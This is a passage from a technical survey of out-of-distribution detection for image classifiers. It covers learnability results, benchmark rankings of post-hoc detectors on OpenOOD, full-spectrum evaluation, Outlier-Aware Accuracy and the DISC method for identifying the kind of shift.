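A more accurate model of the known data doesn't necessarily make a better detector. In an example from Li and colleagues, known inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and new inputs follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A detector that uses the correct known mean scores each input by its distance from 0 and reaches an AUROC of 85.5%. A detector that wrongly places the known mean far to the left scores higher values as more novel and reaches 92.1%, the best possible result. If the new inputs had a mean of −2 instead, the accurate detector would still reach 85.5%, but the inaccurate one would fall to 7.9%. It is impossible to tell from the known data alone whether the new inputs will have a higher or lower mean.

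Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. They call OOD detection learnable for a family of situations if a single training method, given only known data, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error in every situation as its training set grows. Each situation consists of a distribution of known inputs, a distribution of new inputs and the share of new inputs in use. They prove that detection is not learnable under these conditions:

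- The family allows any share of new inputs, and the detector doesn't know the share.
- In at least one situation, the known and new distributions overlap.
- In that situation, the available models include one that makes no errors on the known inputs and one that makes no errors on the new inputs. These can be different models, and a model that flags everything satisfies the requirement for new inputs.

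Suppose there are three kinds of image, A, B and C. Known images are half A and half B, and new images are half B and half C. A detector has to either accept or flag B. If it accepts B, it misses half the new images, and if it flags B, it rejects half the known ones. When 10% of inputs are new, accepting B gives an error rate of 5% and flagging it gives 45%. When 90% are new, the two rates are reversed. The training images contain no information about what share of inputs will be new, so adding more of them cannot lead a detector to the best choice in both cases.

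Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that every learnable situation must meet. If $\alpha$ is the share of new inputs, $R^{\alpha}$ the combined error and $R^{\text{in}}$ and $R^{\text{out}}$ the errors on known and new inputs, then over the available models $g$,

$$\min_g R^{\alpha}(g) = (1-\alpha)\min_g R^{\text{in}}(g) + \alpha \min_g R^{\text{out}}(g)$$

In the example, the right-hand side is zero because a detector that accepts every image never rejects a known one, and a detector that flags every image never misses a new one. The left-hand side is 5% when 10% of the inputs are new.

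The theorem rules out a guarantee across the whole family, but it doesn't mean that every detector fails wherever there is overlap. A detector that accepts A and B and flags C catches half the new images with no false alarms, and its AUROC is 75%. The best possible ranking also treats B as more suspicious than A and reaches 87.5%, but finding it requires knowing where the overlap lies. If another source of new images overlapped with A instead of B, the best ranking would put A above B, and a detector trained only on known images could not tell the two sources apart. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility result to AUROC on this basis.

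Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable even when no input could be both known and new, for example with neural networks of fixed size and infinitely many possible inputs. A finite training set never determines exactly where the known classes end. Fang and colleagues also identify learnable cases, including images that differ clearly from the known ones in both label and style, which are usually called far-OOD.

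*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection is not always learnable, even when known and new inputs don't overlap and the definition of learnability is relaxed to let the number of training examples needed depend on the distribution. This disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. Detection becomes learnable if every new input lies more than some fixed distance $\tau$ from all possible known inputs. The detector can then accept any input within $\tau$ of a training example and flag everything else. It never accepts a new input, and it rejects fewer known ones as the training set grows.

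This rule is close to the nearest-neighbour score, and it shows why detecting novel inputs across a narrow gap takes many training examples. The examples must be dense enough that nearly every known input has one within $\tau$. In $d$ dimensions, halving $\tau$ multiplies the number of examples needed by roughly $2^d$, which is about a thousand when $d = 10$. Near-OOD inputs can therefore be impossible to detect in practice even where the theory allows it.

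Garov and Chaudhuri also assume that the detector knows the share of new inputs, which makes some overlapping cases learnable. In the three-image example, a detector that knows the share is 10% can accept B. They suggest that practical detectors do better than the older theory implied because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that no method can guarantee better than random performance without assumptions about which new inputs matter, so detectors still need some such properties.

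Li and colleagues call the use of classifiers trained only on known data to detect novel inputs "fundamentally flawed". Their experiments show that such detectors make errors that a better scoring function can't remove. In OpenOOD, however, the same kind of detector separates far-OOD images from ImageNet with an AUROC of 96%. That is enough for some uses, as long as the operator doesn't expect the same performance on classes similar to the known ones.

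Photographs of different classes probably rarely overlap, apart from labelling mistakes. But a post-hoc detector works from the network's features or outputs, not the photograph itself. In the test with airplanes, cats and trucks, dogs and cats overlapped because the network had mapped them to the same feature vectors. Training on more photographs of the same three classes would probably not separate them, but training that rewards learning the difference could.

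## Why do detectors change rank between near and far tests?

Logit scores and distance scores miss different inputs, so the detector that is best at flagging house numbers may not be the best at flagging unseen species. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues ran 19 post-hoc detectors on the same ResNet-50, with ImageNet-1K as the known data. The table gives the AUROC and rank of eight of them.

| Detector | Far AUROC | Far rank | Near AUROC | Near rank |
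|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 95.74 | 1 | 78.17 | 1 |
| ReAct | 93.67 | 2 | 77.38 | 2 |
| ViM | 92.68 | 3 | 72.08 | 14 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance (KNN) | 90.18 | 7 | 71.10 | 15 |
| Maximum logit | 89.57 | 8 | 76.46 | 6 |
| Temperature scaling | 87.56 | 13 | 77.14 | 3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 86.38 | 14 | 76.99 | 4 |
| MSP | 85.23 | 15 | 76.02 | 7 |

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant fitted on known data, then applies MSP. ViM scores 5.1 points higher than temperature scaling on the far group and 5.1 points lower on the near group.

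These figures come from a single trained network, and neighbouring ranks often differ by less than half a point, so another network could easily swap them. Larger changes in rank are more reliable. On ImageNet-200, where Zhang and colleagues averaged three training runs, MSP falls from 2nd of 20 on the near group to 11th on the far group, while KNN rises from 9th to 2nd. On CIFAR-100, ViM again ranks 14th on near and 3rd on far.

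### What ViM, KNN, ReAct and ASH compute

ViM finds the directions in which the training feature vectors vary most and measures the length of the part of a new feature vector that lies outside them. It converts this length into a logit for an added "none of these" class and classifies an input as novel when that logit is large compared with the logits of the real classes.

KNN is the nearest-neighbour distance described in the first section. It does not use the classifier's final layer, so the classifier's confidence has no direct effect on the score.

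ReAct caps every element of the feature vector at a fixed level, which developers set at a high percentile of the activations on known data. It then passes the capped vector through the final layer and computes the energy score.

For each input, ASH deletes a large share of the activations in a late layer, keeping the strongest and simplifying or rescaling them. The rest of the network runs unchanged, and the score is again usually the energy.

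### Doubt between classes and distance from the data

Detectors probably change rank because confidence scores respond to the network's uncertainty between known classes, whereas feature scores respond to any departure from the training data. Suppose, in a made-up example, that a network has only two features, with training examples of cats at (−1, 0) and dogs at (1, 0). The final layer ignores the second feature, and the dog logit minus the cat logit is four times the first feature.

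| Input | Features | Softmax confidence | Distance to nearest training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | (1, 0.1) | 98% | 0.1 |
| Unusual dog | (1, 1.5) | 98% | 1.5 |
| New object between the classes | (0, 0) | 50% | 1 |
| New object beyond the dogs | (5, 0) | nearly 100% | 4 |

A confidence-based detector catches the object between the classes but misses the one beyond the dogs. Using distance instead catches the object beyond the dogs, but ranks the one between the classes as more familiar than the unusual dog.

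In *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues built two toy datasets on the same principle. In one, the new points lie far from both the known points and the boundary between the classes, and a distance score reaches an AUROC of 100% while MSP gets 0%. In the other, the new points lie close to the boundary, with a few stray known points near them, and MSP reaches 100% while the distance score falls to 32.5%. The classifiers used for both scores label every known test point correctly in both datasets, so classification accuracy does not show which score will fail.

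Real near-OOD images probably resemble the second case more often. In Dietterich and Guyer's plot, for example, most images of held-out classes lay between the clusters of known classes. Textures and digits probably resemble the first case more often.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* provides evidence that MSP measures the classifier's uncertainty. In separating known images that the classifier labelled correctly from known images that it mislabelled, MSP had an AUROC of 84.75%. KNN had 63.15%, and GRAM, which looks for unusual correlations among activations in several layers, had 50.03%, which is about chance. MSP therefore also confuses difficult known images with new ones. Its AUROC for detecting new images was 90.72% against correctly labelled known images but 67.70% against mislabelled ones. KNN's AUROC dropped less, from 89.13% to 83.96%.

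Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, found a similar division. They tested how well methods detect three kinds of input on which a classifier's predictions should not be trusted, namely images from known classes that it mislabels, near-OOD images and far-OOD images. In one benchmark, 40 CIFAR-100 classes were known and the other 60 served as near-OOD. Methods that worked well for finding mislabelled images did poorly on OOD detection, and popular OOD methods could make it harder to find mislabelled images. An ensemble of separately trained classifiers did best overall but still had room for improvement on OOD images.

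The explanation doesn't fit every case. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, KNN leads OpenOOD's near list and comes second on the far list. Distance may be more informative there because the network separates only ten classes and does so accurately. The relative Mahalanobis distance is a feature score, yet on ImageNet-1K it ranks like a confidence score. Its correction cancels the directions that don't separate the known classes, and far images may differ from the training data mostly in those directions. But on CIFAR-100, it has the best far AUROC of any post-hoc detector.

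Some detectors belong to both families. *One Model, Many Behaviors* classes ViM, ReAct and ASH as hybrids because they use both the feature vector and the logits. ViM still ranks similarly to the feature-based KNN on ImageNet-1K, perhaps because the length of the feature vector's residual dominates its score.

ReAct and ASH lead both lists, and both improve on plain energy more in the far group than in the near group. Energy alone scores 75.89% on the near group and 89.47% on the far group. ReAct adds 1.5 points on near and 4.2 on far, and ASH adds 2.3 and 6.3. A simplified example shows why capping feature values might help more with far inputs. Suppose the dog logit is the sum of four features, and a dog has values 2, 2, 2 and 2, a texture has 9, 0, 0 and 0, and a fox has 2, 2, 2 and 0. The logits are 8, 9 and 6, so the texture looks more familiar than the dog. A cap of 3 lowers the texture's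 logit to 3 but leaves the dog's and fox's unchanged, because none of their features exceeds the cap.

### Why near and far scores still rise together

Zhang and colleagues report that near scores are roughly proportional to far scores on ImageNet-1K, and the correlation between near and far AUROC across the 19 post-hoc detectors is about 0.90. This seems to contradict the reversals, but much of the correlation comes from the best and worst detectors. ASH and ReAct are at the top on both tests, and the same four weak detectors, including the plain Mahalanobis distance, are at the bottom.

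Thirteen detectors fall between these extremes, all within about 6 points of each other on the near group and 7.5 on the far group. The rank correlation between their near and far scores is −0.81, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means exactly opposite ones. So among the detectors that a developer would seriously compare, a better far score usually goes with a worse near score.

Mukhoti and colleagues found that models rank in broadly the same order on their generated near-OOD images and on standard test sets. For example, with softmax confidence as the score, their four Vision Transformers rank in the same order on the generated ImageNet set and on ImageNet-O.

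| Vision Transformer | ImageNet-O | Generated near-OOD set |
|---|---|---|
| Large, small patches | 90.69 | 82.68 |
| Large, large patches | 88.91 | 80.06 |
| Base, small patches | 88.13 | 79.72 |
| Base, large patches | 82.96 | 75.43 |

Both results can hold because this comparison changes the network and keeps the score fixed, while the OpenOOD ranking changes the score and keeps the network fixed. A network with better features can improve near and far detection together, as when AugMix training improved ASH's results on both. Changing the score only changes how a detector uses the network's existing features, and a method that gives more weight to one kind of evidence can lose some of the other.

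Mukhoti and colleagues also compare two kinds of test set that don't correspond to near and far. Some of their standard sets are near, such as CIFAR-100 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, so the stable order is weak evidence that a model that does well on house numbers will also do well on unseen species.

### Rank also depends on the network

Tajwar and colleagues compared detectors on 16 pairs of known and new datasets, using one network design and one training procedure, and concluded that no method is consistently best. One of the detectors was ODIN, which computes softmax confidence at a high temperature and can slightly alter the input image. With all the training data, Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on 14 of the 16 pairs and ODIN on 12. With a tenth of the training data, it beat MSP on only 7 pairs and ODIN on 3. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the drop to the covariance matrix, which is hard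 to estimate from few examples. The ranking of detectors can therefore change with the amount of training data, even when the network design and both datasets stay the same.

The network's architecture also affects how well a detector does. Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-T, and found that ASH and ReAct did much worse on them than on ResNet-50, while the relative Mahalanobis distance did much better on transformers than on ResNets. They suspect that researchers have tailored most post-hoc detectors to convolutional networks such as ResNet. ReAct caps the largest activations and ASH deletes the smallest. These rules may act very differently on a transformer, because its final features can be positive or negative, whereas a ResNet's are never negative.

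*One Model, Many Behaviors* isolates the effect of training by keeping the architecture and the known data fixed. It tests 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. The recipes include different image distortions, training on deliberately perturbed images, and self-supervised training followed by a new final layer. The eight test sets form four groups: OpenOOD's near group, its far group, a group of digits and clothing pictures, and a group of synthetic images such as those from a faulty sensor.

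The study splits the variation in AUROC into shares for each factor. The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* gives the complete breakdown.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Kind of OOD data | 34.22% |
| Combination of network and detector | 21.05% |
| Network alone | 9.69% |
| Combination of all three | 8.66% |
| Detector alone | 7.08% |
| Combination of detector and kind of OOD data | 5.30% |
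| Combination of network and kind of OOD data | 3.39% |
| Unexplained | 10.62% |

The effect of a "combination" here means what remains after accounting for the average effect of each factor. Rank reversals that hold for every network, such as those caused by a detector that always does better on far than on near images, are counted in the 5.30%. The match between network and detector accounts for about four times as much, so it is more important for a developer to know how a detector behaves on the network in use than what kind of shift to expect. Without the near group, this match accounts for about a third of the variation, partly because most detectors do poorly on near images whatever the network.

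The reason seems to be that training recipes change the activation patterns that some detectors rely on. MixUp and CutMix, which train on blends or collages of two photographs, compress the feature vectors and narrow the spread of the maximum logit. ReAct, ASH and SCALE, a method related to ASH, do best or nearly best with the original ResNet-50 recipe, on which their developers probably tuned them. SCALE still has the best average rank across the 56 networks, 5.15 out of 21, but its results vary widely between recipes. GRAM has an average rank of 6.54 but varies less, and its AUROC averages only 1.74 points below its result on the original network.

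GRAM also shows how much a detector's rank can depend on its implementation. In OpenOOD v1.5 it ranks 16th of 19 on both ImageNet-1K lists. *One Model, Many Behaviors* uses a different implementation that follows the original method's details and reads activations from intermediate layers. The extra test groups may also favour GRAM, since early layers carry useful information about digits and synthetic images.

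### Choosing a detector when the kind of shift is unknown

Averaging near and far AUROC is a reasonable way to choose a detector only if novel inputs will come equally from both groups. The AUROC on a mixture is the average of the two AUROCs, weighted by each group's share of the novel inputs. On OpenOOD's ResNet-50, ViM beats temperature scaling if fewer than about half of the novel inputs resemble the near group, and loses to it if more do. ASH beats both on this network whatever the mixture.

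On a network where ASH does badly, a combined score might reduce the need to guess. Schmidt, Schenk and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Approach Towards Active Learning and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, combine a distance measure with energy in a method they call SISOM. They compute the distance $d_{\text{in}}$ from an input to the nearest training example of its predicted class, and the distance $d_{\text{out}}$ to the nearest example of any other class. The score is

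$$S = \min(\bar r, 1)\, S_{\text{energy}} + \max(1 - \bar r, 0)\, r, \qquad r = \frac{d_{\text{in}}}{d_{\text{out}}}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average ratio on the training data. A low $\bar r$ means that the classes are well separated, and the score then gives more weight to the distance ratio.

In the two-feature example, the ratio is 0.05 for the typical dog, 0.6 for the unusual dog, 0.67 for the object beyond the dogs and 1 for the object between the classes. It therefore ranks both new objects above both dogs, which neither confidence nor plain distance does. The weighting is less convincing because energy and the ratio have different scales. In Liu and colleagues' example, the energies of a known and a new photograph differ by about 4, while the ratio usually varies by less than 1, so with equal weights energy would dominate the combined score. Schmidt and colleagues report that SISOM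 ranked first on two OpenOOD benchmarks and second on a third. *One Model, Many Behaviors* did not test SISOM, but the hybrid SCALE had the best average rank among its 21 detectors, so combining features with logits can work on many networks.

An operator can also run two detectors and flag an input if either one does. To keep the total false alarm rate at 5%, the operator sets each detector's rate to 2.5%. The next table uses the equal-spread model from the first section to estimate the share of new inputs caught on ImageNet-1K.

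| Detector | Near inputs caught | Far inputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling alone | 28% | 49% |
| ViM alone | 21% | 66% |
| Both, if they catch the same inputs | 18% | 54% |
| Both, if their catches are independent | 29% | 71% |
| ASH alone | 29% | 78% |

Running both detectors is only worthwhile if they catch different inputs. Even if their detections are independent, the pair does no better than ASH on this network.

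For networks with standard training, *One Model, Many Behaviors* recommends the top detectors from established benchmarks. For networks with heavier regularisation or unusual recipes, it recommends KNN, GRAM or the relative Mahalanobis distance, or testing detectors on the network itself. But a detector that is stable across training recipes is not necessarily good at near-OOD detection. KNN, for example, ranks 15th on the near list. Of the three, the relative Mahalanobis distance is the safest first choice when new inputs are likely to resemble known classes, because it ranks 4th on that list and suits transformers.

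Testing the detectors directly is better than relying on any of these rules. The operator can retrain the classifier with the same recipe but without a few of its classes, then use those classes as near-OOD data and an unrelated dataset as far-OOD data. If missing a near input would be as harmful as missing a far one, the operator should compare the detectors on the lower of their two scores, which will usually be the near-OOD score, and choose the detector for which it is highest.

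## Should a known class under unfamiliar conditions be flagged?

The detector comparisons so far used ordinary test photographs as the known inputs. In practice, a classifier also receives images of known classes under unfamiliar conditions, such as a dog in fog or a pencil drawing of a dog. Some researchers want the detector to accept these inputs, because "dog" is one of the classes. Others want it to flag every input that the classifier is likely to get wrong. A detector can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

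### Flagging only new classes

Ahmed and Courville argue that a model should be robust to changes such as a different camera or stronger image compression, and that a detector should flag only semantic changes. Which changes are semantic depends on the task. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a scene classifier, which has to recognise how a room is put together. An object classifier only has to recognise the bed, and should do so despite the odd location. They argue that asking the object classifier to be less certain about a bed in a kitchen would amount to asking for a biased model.

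Whether an input is OOD therefore depends on the task. Ahmed and Courville apply this to density models, which estimate how probable an input is. Researchers often present these models as independent of any later task. A density model might give the photograph a low probability because of the bed, the kitchen, the lighting or the camera. An operator can't tell from the probability alone which of these was the cause, or whether it matters.

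Zhang and colleagues give two more reasons to accept known classes under changed conditions. A person sorting photographs into dogs and cars would not call a blurry dog unknown. Also, systems usually withhold the classifier's answer when the detector flags an input, so flagging the blurry dog can throw away a correct answer. In *COOkeD*, Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) also count such inputs as in-distribution, reasoning that the classifier should be able to label them.

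That reasoning describes what a good classifier would do, but the classifier in use may not do it. The formal definition that Zhang and colleagues propose doesn't answer the question either. Under it, a distribution is OOD if almost all of its probability lies where the training distribution has almost none. Drawings of dogs would meet this definition if the training distribution contained no drawings, yet Zhang and colleagues treat them as in-distribution because their label is on the list.

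### Flagging likely errors

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) propose judging runtime monitors, which discard a model's unsafe predictions before they can do harm, by how well they discard incorrect predictions. They call this task out-of-model-scope detection. In their experiments on popular datasets, very good OOD results could give a false impression of safety, and comparing monitors on OOD detection did not identify the one best at catching errors. Removing erroneous examples from the training data also helped to train better monitors.

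*Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) uses the same standard. Averly and Chao want a detector to find the examples that a deployed model cannot predict correctly, and they call the decision to reject an example "model-specific". If a classifier recognises the dog in a pencil drawing, its detector should accept the drawing. If another classifier calls the same drawing a cat, its detector should flag it. Both detectors should flag every fox, because neither classifier has a fox class. Averly and Chao present this as a way to cover both semantic and covariate shift in one framework.

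This standard has two drawbacks. The correct decision for an image can change whenever developers retrain the classifier, so a test set cannot have fixed "flag" and "accept" labels. A flag also no longer means that something is new, so a biologist searching for undiscovered species would receive photographs of common species that the classifier misidentified along with the new ones.

Wang and colleagues argue for detecting covariate shift itself. If a car's perception system is trained to recognise vehicles in daylight and then used at night, the categories are familiar, but the system will probably perform worse. The researchers would prefer a classifier that works in the dark, but they want a detector because current classifiers often don't. A detector's warning is most useful for a whole stream of images. One night photograph may be easy to classify, but from a thousand in a row, the operator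 can tell that the error rate measured in daylight no longer applies.

### How much full-spectrum detection lowers the scores

Full-spectrum detection turns the first position into a test. The detector must flag new classes and accept known ones under both ordinary and changed conditions. For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues kept the near and far groups of OpenOOD v1.5 and added three sets to the 45,000 ordinary test photographs:

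- 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. The sample is spread evenly over the 75 combinations.
- All of ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the classes in other styles, such as drawings and other artistic renditions.
- All of ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set for the same 1,000 classes. Its photographs look ordinary, but the selection of images differs.

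The near AUROC of most detectors fell by more than ten points. The table shows the results for MSP, MOS and SHE. MOS is a training method that arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy. SHE compares an input's feature vector with patterns stored from the training images of each class.

| Method | Near: standard | Near: full-spectrum | Far: standard | Far: full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
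| MSP | 76.02 | 60.79 | 85.23 | 72.32 |
| SHE | 73.78 | 61.21 | 90.92 | 83.04 |
| MOS | 72.85 | 66.17 | 82.75 | not given |

MOS lost the least on the near group, 6.7 points against 15.2 for MSP, although it started lower. Under the equal-spread model from the first section, MSP would have to flag about 90% of known images to catch 95% of near-OOD images, up from 74%, so the classifier would hardly ever give an answer.

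The averages hide an even weaker result on the shifted images themselves. ImageNet-R has 30,000 images and ImageNet-V2 has 10,000, so the known images consist of 45,000 ordinary and 50,000 shifted ones. Writing $A$ for the near AUROC of MSP on the shifted images alone, and weighting each part by its size,

$$60.79 = \tfrac{45}{95} \times 76.02 + \tfrac{50}{95} \times A$$

which gives $A \approx 47\%$. MSP therefore ranks a drawn or corrupted image of a known class as slightly more novel, on average, than a photograph of a new class. The same calculation gives about 61% for MSP on the far group and about 60% for MOS on the near group.

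AugMix, which trains on distorted copies of each photograph, helped here too. It raised SHE's full-spectrum near AUROC from 61.21% to 69.66%, the best near result in the study, but raised MSP's by only 2.35 points. SHE's far score hardly changed (83.06% with AugMix).

Later detectors score higher, but the drop remains. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list results from the OpenOOD leaderboard for the same ResNet-50, averaged over the near and far groups.

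| Detector | Standard | Full-spectrum | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE | 88.94 | 76.76 | 12.2 |
| ASH | 86.95 | 73.64 | 13.3 |
| MSP | 80.63 | 66.55 | 14.1 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 80.64 | 63.92 | 16.7 |
| Maximum logit | 83.01 | 65.70 | 17.3 |

The size of the drop doesn't depend simply on whether a score uses confidence or distance, since the maximum logit loses slightly more than nearest-neighbour distance.

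### Many of the false alarms are on wrong answers

The classifier labels 76.18% of the ordinary photographs correctly but only 54.35% of the mixed set. Given the sizes of the sets, its accuracy on the shifted images is about 35%. The next table divides the 95,000 images of known classes by condition and by whether the classifier labels them correctly, and shows what an ideal detector would do under each of the three positions.

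| Known images | Number | Flag new classes only | Flag errors | Flag any shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, labelled correctly | 34,300 | accept | accept | accept |
| Ordinary, labelled wrongly | 10,700 | accept | flag | accept |
| Shifted, labelled correctly | 17,400 | accept | accept | flag |
| Shifted, labelled wrongly | 32,600 | accept | flag | flag |

The positions give different answers for nearly two-thirds of the known images. Full-spectrum AUROC follows the "new classes only" column, so it penalises a detector for flagging any of the 43,300 known images that the classifier gets wrong, about 46% of all known images. If MSP flagged known images regardless of whether the classifier was right, about 46% of its false alarms would be misclassified images. The true share is probably higher, because MSP tends to give misclassified images lower confidence.

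This weakens Zhang and colleagues' argument that flags discard useful answers, because the classifier is wrong on about two-thirds of the shifted images. The argument still holds for the 17,400 shifted images that the classifier gets right. The argument from human judgment holds for all the shifted images, since a person would recognise the dog whether or not the classifier did. But an operator who adopts this position has to accept the wrong labels too, or find another way to catch them.

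If the goal is to flag errors, a low full-spectrum score doesn't by itself show whether a detector is good or bad. An AUROC of 47% would be acceptable if MSP flagged mainly the drawings that the classifier gets wrong, but the score doesn't show how MSP treats the drawings that the classifier gets right. Kim, Koo and Hwang found that methods good at catching mislabelled images did poorly on OOD detection, which suggests that a single score is unlikely to do both well.

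Flagging every shift has little benefit on this data. It would reject 17,400 correct answers and miss 10,700 ordinary photographs with wrong labels. It would also flag routine medical slides just because another laboratory had stained them.

Improving the classifier reduces the disagreement, because both sides would accept the additional images it learns to label correctly. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues average the class probabilities of the ResNet-50, CLIP, and a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features. With a large CLIP model, accuracy on the mixed set rose from 54.35% to 74.33%. The average full-spectrum AUROC was 75.44%, slightly below the 76.76% of SCALE, but SCALE leaves accuracy at 54.35%. An operator who cares about wrong answers would probably prefer the combination, which produces little more than half as many on known inputs.

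### Outlier-Aware Accuracy

Wang and colleagues introduced Outlier-Aware Accuracy (OAA) to measure robustness and detection together. It counts two kinds of outcome as correct at a given threshold. One is an image that the detector accepts and the classifier labels correctly, whether the image is ordinary or shifted. The other is a shifted image that the detector flags and the classifier would have labelled wrongly. If $p^{ci}$ and $p^{co}$ are the numbers of these outcomes, and $|\mathcal{D}^{id}|$ and $|\mathcal{D}^{ood}|$ the numbers of ordinary and shifted test images,

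$$\text{OAA} = \frac{p^{ci} + p^{co}}{|\mathcal{D}^{id}| + |\mathcal{D}^{ood}|}$$

The mean OAA (mOAA) averages this over $N$ thresholds.

Suppose a test set contains 100 ordinary and 100 blurred photographs of known classes, and the classifier labels 80 of the ordinary ones and 50 of the blurred ones correctly. At a moderate threshold, the detector flags 5 ordinary photographs, of which 3 were correctly labelled, and 40 blurred ones, of which 10 were correctly labelled.

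| Threshold | Accepted, labelled correctly | Blurred, flagged, labelled wrongly | OAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 80 + 50 = 130 | 0 | 65% |
| Middling | 77 + 40 = 117 | 30 | 73.5% |
| Flags everything | 0 | 50 | 25% |

In a full-spectrum test, all 40 flagged blurred photographs would count as false alarms. Under OAA, the detector gets credit for 30 of them but not for the ten that the classifier had right. Wang and colleagues found a similar turning point in their results, a threshold at which OAA is highest.

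OAA doesn't fully match the error-based position, because the detector gets no credit for the two misclassified ordinary photographs it flagged, even though this prevented two errors. In the example, OAA cannot exceed 90%, because the classifier mislabels 20 ordinary photographs, which can never count as correct. The mean has another weakness, since it includes thresholds that nobody would use. Over the three thresholds in the table it is 54.5%, lower than the system would score with no detector.

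mOAA differs little between scoring rules. On a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, it was 0.661 for MSP, 0.658 for the maximum logit and 0.655 for energy. These gaps are too small to establish a ranking, but the order is the reverse of that for detecting covariate shift, where energy separated both corrupted images and artistic renditions from ordinary images better than MSP did. Energy's advantage at detecting changed images therefore didn't help it identify the images that the classifier misclassified. Outlier exposure with a large collection of web photographs gave the lowest values, between 0.583 and 0.623 depending on the score.

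### Reporting the kind of shift

People disagree partly because a single flag covers several situations that call for different responses. A user can retake a blurred photograph, but a new species needs an expert and perhaps a new class in the next version of the model. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a detector should also identify the kind of shift.

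They argue that a single score cannot, in general, tell different kinds of shift apart. They prove that for any score that gives different inputs the same value, at least two different distributions, neither of them the training distribution, produce exactly the same distribution of scores. For example, if the score is the distance from a centre, an input three units to the right of the centre gets the same score as an input three units above it. The proof doesn't show that natural kinds of shift produce identical scores, and it also applies to several scores used together if they still discard some information. The case for using more than one score therefore rests on experiments.

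The DISC method uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images of the known data. It adds several levels of noise to an input, has the model remove the noise each time, and compares each noisy version with its cleaned-up version. The comparisons measure differences in pixels, local structure, texture and frequency, and features from a pretrained network, along with how stable the model's internal representation is. An anomaly detector trained on these measurements for known data classifies the input as normal or anomalous, and a small classifier trained on labelled examples identifies the source of the shift.

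Jaziri and colleagues tested this with five sources of shifted or new data for each known dataset. For CIFAR-10, three were altered versions of its own images (small adversarial changes, horizontal flips and black pixels covering 20% of the image), and the other two were images of butterflies and handwritten digits. For ImageNet, they used ImageNet-A, ImageNet-O, ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10 and digits. The table gives the AUROC for ordinary detection and the accuracy in naming the source, both as percentages.

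| Input to the classifier | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-10: source named | ImageNet: AUROC | ImageNet: source named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 81.87 | 43.09 | 50.59 | 23.48 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.15 | 49.59 | 64.03 | 18.98 |
| All single scores together | not given | 70.84 | not given | 33.74 |
| DISC | 82.61 | 71.31 | 74.04 | 62.03 |

With only one score on ImageNet, the classifier did little better than the 20% expected from guessing among five equally common sources. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary scores together did as well as DISC, so the improvement there came from using several scores, not from the diffusion model. On ImageNet, DISC did much better. When a clustering method had to sort the inputs without labelled examples, DISC's accuracy fell to 51% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on ImageNet.

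Naming the source is easier than deciding whether an input belongs to a known class. The classifier learned from examples of the same five sources it later had to name, and Lee and Kang's results with left-out datasets suggest that such a classifier may do much worse on a source it has never seen. A new species photographed under ordinary conditions might not fit any of the five. DISC also takes more compute than a single-pass score because it needs many passes through the diffusion model for each input. An operator who knows that an image is corrupted still doesn't know whether the classifier classified it correctly, so a system that has to withhold wrong answers would also need an estimate of the classifier's error.

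## Do better classifiers and larger pretrained models close the gap?

If more accurate classifiers also detected new classes more reliably, ordinary progress in image recognition would gradually solve near-OOD detection. But higher accuracy could make detection worse, because a strong classifier may specialise so much in its known classes that it becomes insensitive to everything else.

### Accuracy on the known classes

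In 2021, Vaze and colleagues trained a small network on the standard open-set benchmarks, which divide classes into known and new ones (20 and 180 for TinyImageNet, for example). They used ordinary training and two versions of the reciprocal-point method, with five class splits per dataset. Accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting the new ones had a correlation of 0.95.

That figure pools different datasets. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and unseen digits are easy to detect, whereas TinyImageNet is hard in both respects. Such differences would produce a high correlation even if better classifiers were no better at detection within each dataset. Vaze and colleagues ran a stricter test on ImageNet-1K, keeping the known classes fixed and varying the network across several families. They used the easy and hard splits of their Semantic Shift Benchmark. The correlation was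 0.63 on the easy split and 0.88 on the hard one. Within the ResNet family, it was 1.00 and 0.99.

They then tried to improve detection by improving the classifier. They trained it for longer, distorted the training images in more varied ways and used label smoothing, which sets the target confidence for the correct class below 100%. The table gives the AUROC on two of the benchmarks.

| Method | CIFAR-10, six known classes | TinyImageNet |
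|---|---|---|
| MSP, as reported in 2018 | 67.7 | 57.7 |
| MSP, better training | 90.1 | 82.7 |
| Maximum logit, better training | 93.6 | 83.0 |
| ARPL+CS, as published | 91.0 | 78.2 |
| ARPL+CS, better training | 93.9 | 82.5 |

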